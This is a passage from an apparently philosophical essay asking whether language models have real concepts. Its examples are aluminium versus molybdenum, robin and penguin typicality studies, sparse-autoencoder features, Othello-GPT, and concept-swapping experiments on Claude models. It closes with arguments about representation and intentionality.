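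In a third test, models wrote questions related to one they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades were wrong by the models' own standards about 31% of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. But many people who know what a third cousin is would struggle with that puzzle, so this test measures reasoning as well as grasp of a concept.

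These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates should not be applied to the much more capable models of 2026. The difference between consistent and conflicting misuse would be worth testing in any model.

### Robins and penguins

Models might also sort things into the right categories but miss finer distinctions within them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with more than 40 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The human data, from experiments that Rosch and others ran in the 1970s, cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The comparison required each model's internal vectors, so it could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

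The researchers first grouped each model's vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with people's categories. Models process text in successive stages called layers, and at their best layer they scored about 0.55 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, which is older and far smaller than most of the others, scored 0.60. So models separate categories such as birds and furniture roughly as people do.

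The results for typicality were much weaker. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin is. If a model's vectors reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. But for most models, the correlation between closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2.

Doing badly on the typicality test is poor evidence that the models lack the concept of a bird, because how typical an example seems is not part of the concept. The test also mainly compared the vectors that models start with, before they process any context, without asking the models any questions. A model could therefore do badly on it and still rank robins as more typical birds than penguins when asked.

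Shani and colleagues also argue that models give up nuance for efficiency. They score a way of dividing items X into categories C by

L = I(X; C) + β · D,

where I(X; C) is how much the category tells you about which item you have, D is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their category, and β sets how much D counts. Lower scores are more efficient, and the models' clusters scored lower than people's categories. But the distances are between the models' own vectors, and the clustering method chooses clusters that make these distances small. We would expect human categories to do worse on this measure even if the models had lost nothing.

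### Looking for a concept inside a model

Clusters can show that a model groups aluminium and molybdenum together as metals, but not whether it also tells them apart. To learn that, researchers need to find out what particular parts of the model's internal activity respond to. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how researchers do this and what it might show about understanding.

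A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to something in the input. Features are hard to find because models seem to store many more of them than they have artificial neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. One solution is to train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to reproduce the model's activity from a long list of possible features while using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each feature most strongly.

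In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to different descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. A coarser feature for bridges or famous landmarks could also have done this, so they checked what else activated it and found that it reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge. They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the altered model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

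Researchers disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, and an autoencoder can split one feature into several.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding. A model has *conceptual understanding* if it has features that bring together different descriptions of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it links features in ways that match the facts and keeps track of changes. It has *principled understanding* if it has found a rule that connects many facts, so it no longer needs to memorise them.

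Their main example of the second grade is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello. It learned only from lists of moves and never saw a board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the state of each square in the model's activity x by calculating scores of the form

w · x + b,

where w is a direction they had found by training on labelled examples and b is a constant. The scores showed with almost perfect accuracy whether a square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held one of the opponent's. When researchers altered this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

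The example of the third grade is a network that learned to add numbers on a circle of 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13, not 126. It memorised the training examples first. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new sums correctly. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and combine them with formulas such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

These results make it hard to claim that language models only match strings of words, but they do not answer the objection about reaching the world. The same lists of moves could have come from people playing with coins on a chequered tablecloth, and the model would have learned the same thing. The grades also apply to particular mechanisms, not to a whole model. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were good enough by then. Beckmann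 and Queloz think this mixture of mechanisms is one way models differ from people.

### Swapping one concept for another

Making a model obsessed with a bridge is a crude intervention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a more precise one. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they tested their method mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they find the direction in its internal activity that makes it more likely to say that word, now or later. They calculate

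J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer],

which is the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the model's final layer, over a thousand different texts. The average matters because it picks out a general readiness to use a word and filters out what happens in one particular sentence.

In one test, researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's internal direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

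They also tested whether one swap would affect several inferences. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

This is the kind of evidence a conceptual-role theorist should want. If the model had only memorised separate sentences about France, we would not expect a single change to alter its answers about capitals, languages and continents together. But even the stronger swap failed in nearly half of the trials, so the model may handle some concepts differently or in several places at once.

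Another experiment supports the second possibility. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. So the model had information about the language in at least two forms, and only one affected its answers to the questions.

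This might help explain why a model can define a concept and then misapply it. Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed these word-related directions, simple recall often survived but multi-step reasoning got much worse. Reciting a definition might be recall, while applying it might depend on something else. Neither team tested this, and the two teams studied different models. More evidence from outside Anthropic would also help. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on a model anyone can download.

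### An aluminium test for models

A text-trained model can state many differences between aluminium and molybdenum that Oscar doesn't know, such as their densities and melting points. This is not surprising if, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, a model learns to draw a distinction when doing so helps it predict the next word. People write about aluminium in connection with foil and aircraft, and about molybdenum in connection with hard steels and very high temperatures. A model that confused the two would make worse predictions, whereas confusing them makes no difference to Oscar's cooking. The model is therefore less likely than Oscar to have the coarse concept of moluminium. If models do have coarse concepts, these are more likely to blur differences that people notice but seldom write down.

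But the model has no pan to inspect, which puts it in almost the opposite position to Oscar, who has a pan but hardly any theory.

A feature that responds both to the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and to pictures of the bridge gives a model some referential competence. Pictures are less useful for telling aluminium from molybdenum, because both are silvery and a photograph doesn't show how heavy a pan is. A model that sees a molybdenum pan will probably call it aluminium, because most silvery pans in photographs are aluminium or steel. Measuring the metal's density would help more. If the metal in the pan takes up 100 cubic centimetres and weighs 1,020 grams, its density is 10.2 grams per cubic centimetre, which is too high for aluminium. A model could get these numbers from a person or from scales connected to it, and metallurgists use instruments too.

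We can use this to test whether a model has a coarse concept or has the concept of aluminium and has misapplied it. An experimenter shows the model a photograph of a molybdenum pan and waits for it to say "aluminium". She then gives it either the measurements or an irrelevant fact, such as the month the owner bought the pan. She also asks whether the pan would melt at 700 °C, which is above aluminium's melting point and far below molybdenum's.

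| | Coarse concept covering both metals | Concept of aluminium, wrongly applied | No settled concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the measurements | still says "aluminium" | withdraws "aluminium" | depends on the wording |
| After the irrelevant fact | still says "aluminium" | still says "aluminium" | depends on the wording |
| Would the pan melt at 700 °C? | same answer before and after the measurements | yes before, no after | no clear relation to the metal it names |
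| When asked for examples of aluminium things | gives things of both metals and accepts them later | gives only aluminium things | rejects some of its own examples |

The test includes an irrelevant fact because chatbots often give in to anyone who seems to be correcting them. The test would not work on Oscar, because he doesn't know that the density rules out aluminium and so might go on calling the pan "aluminium" even if his concept were the public one. The test suits a model because the model can state the densities, so we can see whether it also uses them.

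The researchers' methods also suggest a test inside the model. We could give a model the sentence "The chemical symbol of the metal in most drinks cans is" and replace its internal representation of "aluminium" with that of "molybdenum". If the model has two separate concepts, the answer should change from Al to Mo, and in a sentence about atomic number the same swap should change the answer from 13 to 42. If it has only one coarse concept for both metals, there are no separate representations to swap. The basic method covers only words that are a single token, and "molybdenum" may be several, but Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer words.

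They also made ambiguous words by mixing the input vectors for two countries in different proportions, and put these into ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the model's activity varied smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through, it settled on one country or the other. We could adapt this experiment by mixing "aluminium" and "molybdenum". The model should settle on one metal or the other if it has a concept of each, but not if it has one concept for both.

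### Could the structure be there without any thought?

A sceptic could accept all these results, including success on the aluminium test, and still deny that the model has any intentional states. The argument, as Beckmann and Queloz present it, is that any system which learns to predict data well will contain something that correlates with whatever produced the data. A feature that is active whenever a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge may therefore be only a by-product of good prediction. Similarly, a suitable program could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, but we wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams.

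One reply is that a feature must do more than correlate with something to represent it. According to Yetman and Williams, whose work Beckmann and Queloz discuss, the feature must also help cause the model's behaviour towards that thing, and the model must use it in a way that explains the model's success. Othello-GPT's internal board meets these conditions, because changing the board changes which moves the model makes, and the board's accuracy explains why the model's moves are legal.

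This answers the comparison with jet streams, but the conditions are easy to meet. The float in a cistern rises with the water and shuts a valve, and it works because its height matches the water level. We could say the float represents the water level, but then representing something requires much less than having a thought about it.

A concept must also be something a thinker can misapply. Beckmann and Queloz consider two ways a model's features could meet this condition. One is that people can judge the model's uses of a word to be right or wrong. But people can also judge a printed sentence this way, so this gives the model at most derived intentionality.

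Mollo and Millière argue that training gives features a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so helped animals survive, and a heart that stops pumping fails at that function whether or not anyone observes it. Training likewise keeps the internal states that help a model perform well. If a feature has acquired the function of representing aluminium, the model makes a mistake when molybdenum activates it.

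This is the more promising reply, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, but it is hard to say what the function is. Training rewarded the model for predicting words, so a sceptic can say that the feature's function is to detect texts in which words like "foil" are likely, and that it has nothing to do with metal. That position is harder to defend if the feature also responds to photographs and changes appropriately when the model receives a pan's weight, though it is still possible because photographs and measurements are inputs too. An externalist could add that the texts contain these patterns only because people used and handled aluminium, which would connect the feature to the metal even if nothing inside the model could.

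Even if a feature represents aluminium, it is at most a concept, not a whole belief. The woman's belief about her pan combines with her other beliefs to produce new conclusions. The swaps show something similar in a model, since replacing one country with another changes several conclusions at once. But the woman's belief also affects what she does to get what she wants, and these experiments don't show that a model wants anything. Dennett ties belief to behaviour we can predict by treating a system as rational, so he might think the swaps already show much of what belief requires. A philosopher who thinks that only a creature with wants can have beliefs would need evidence that the model wants things.
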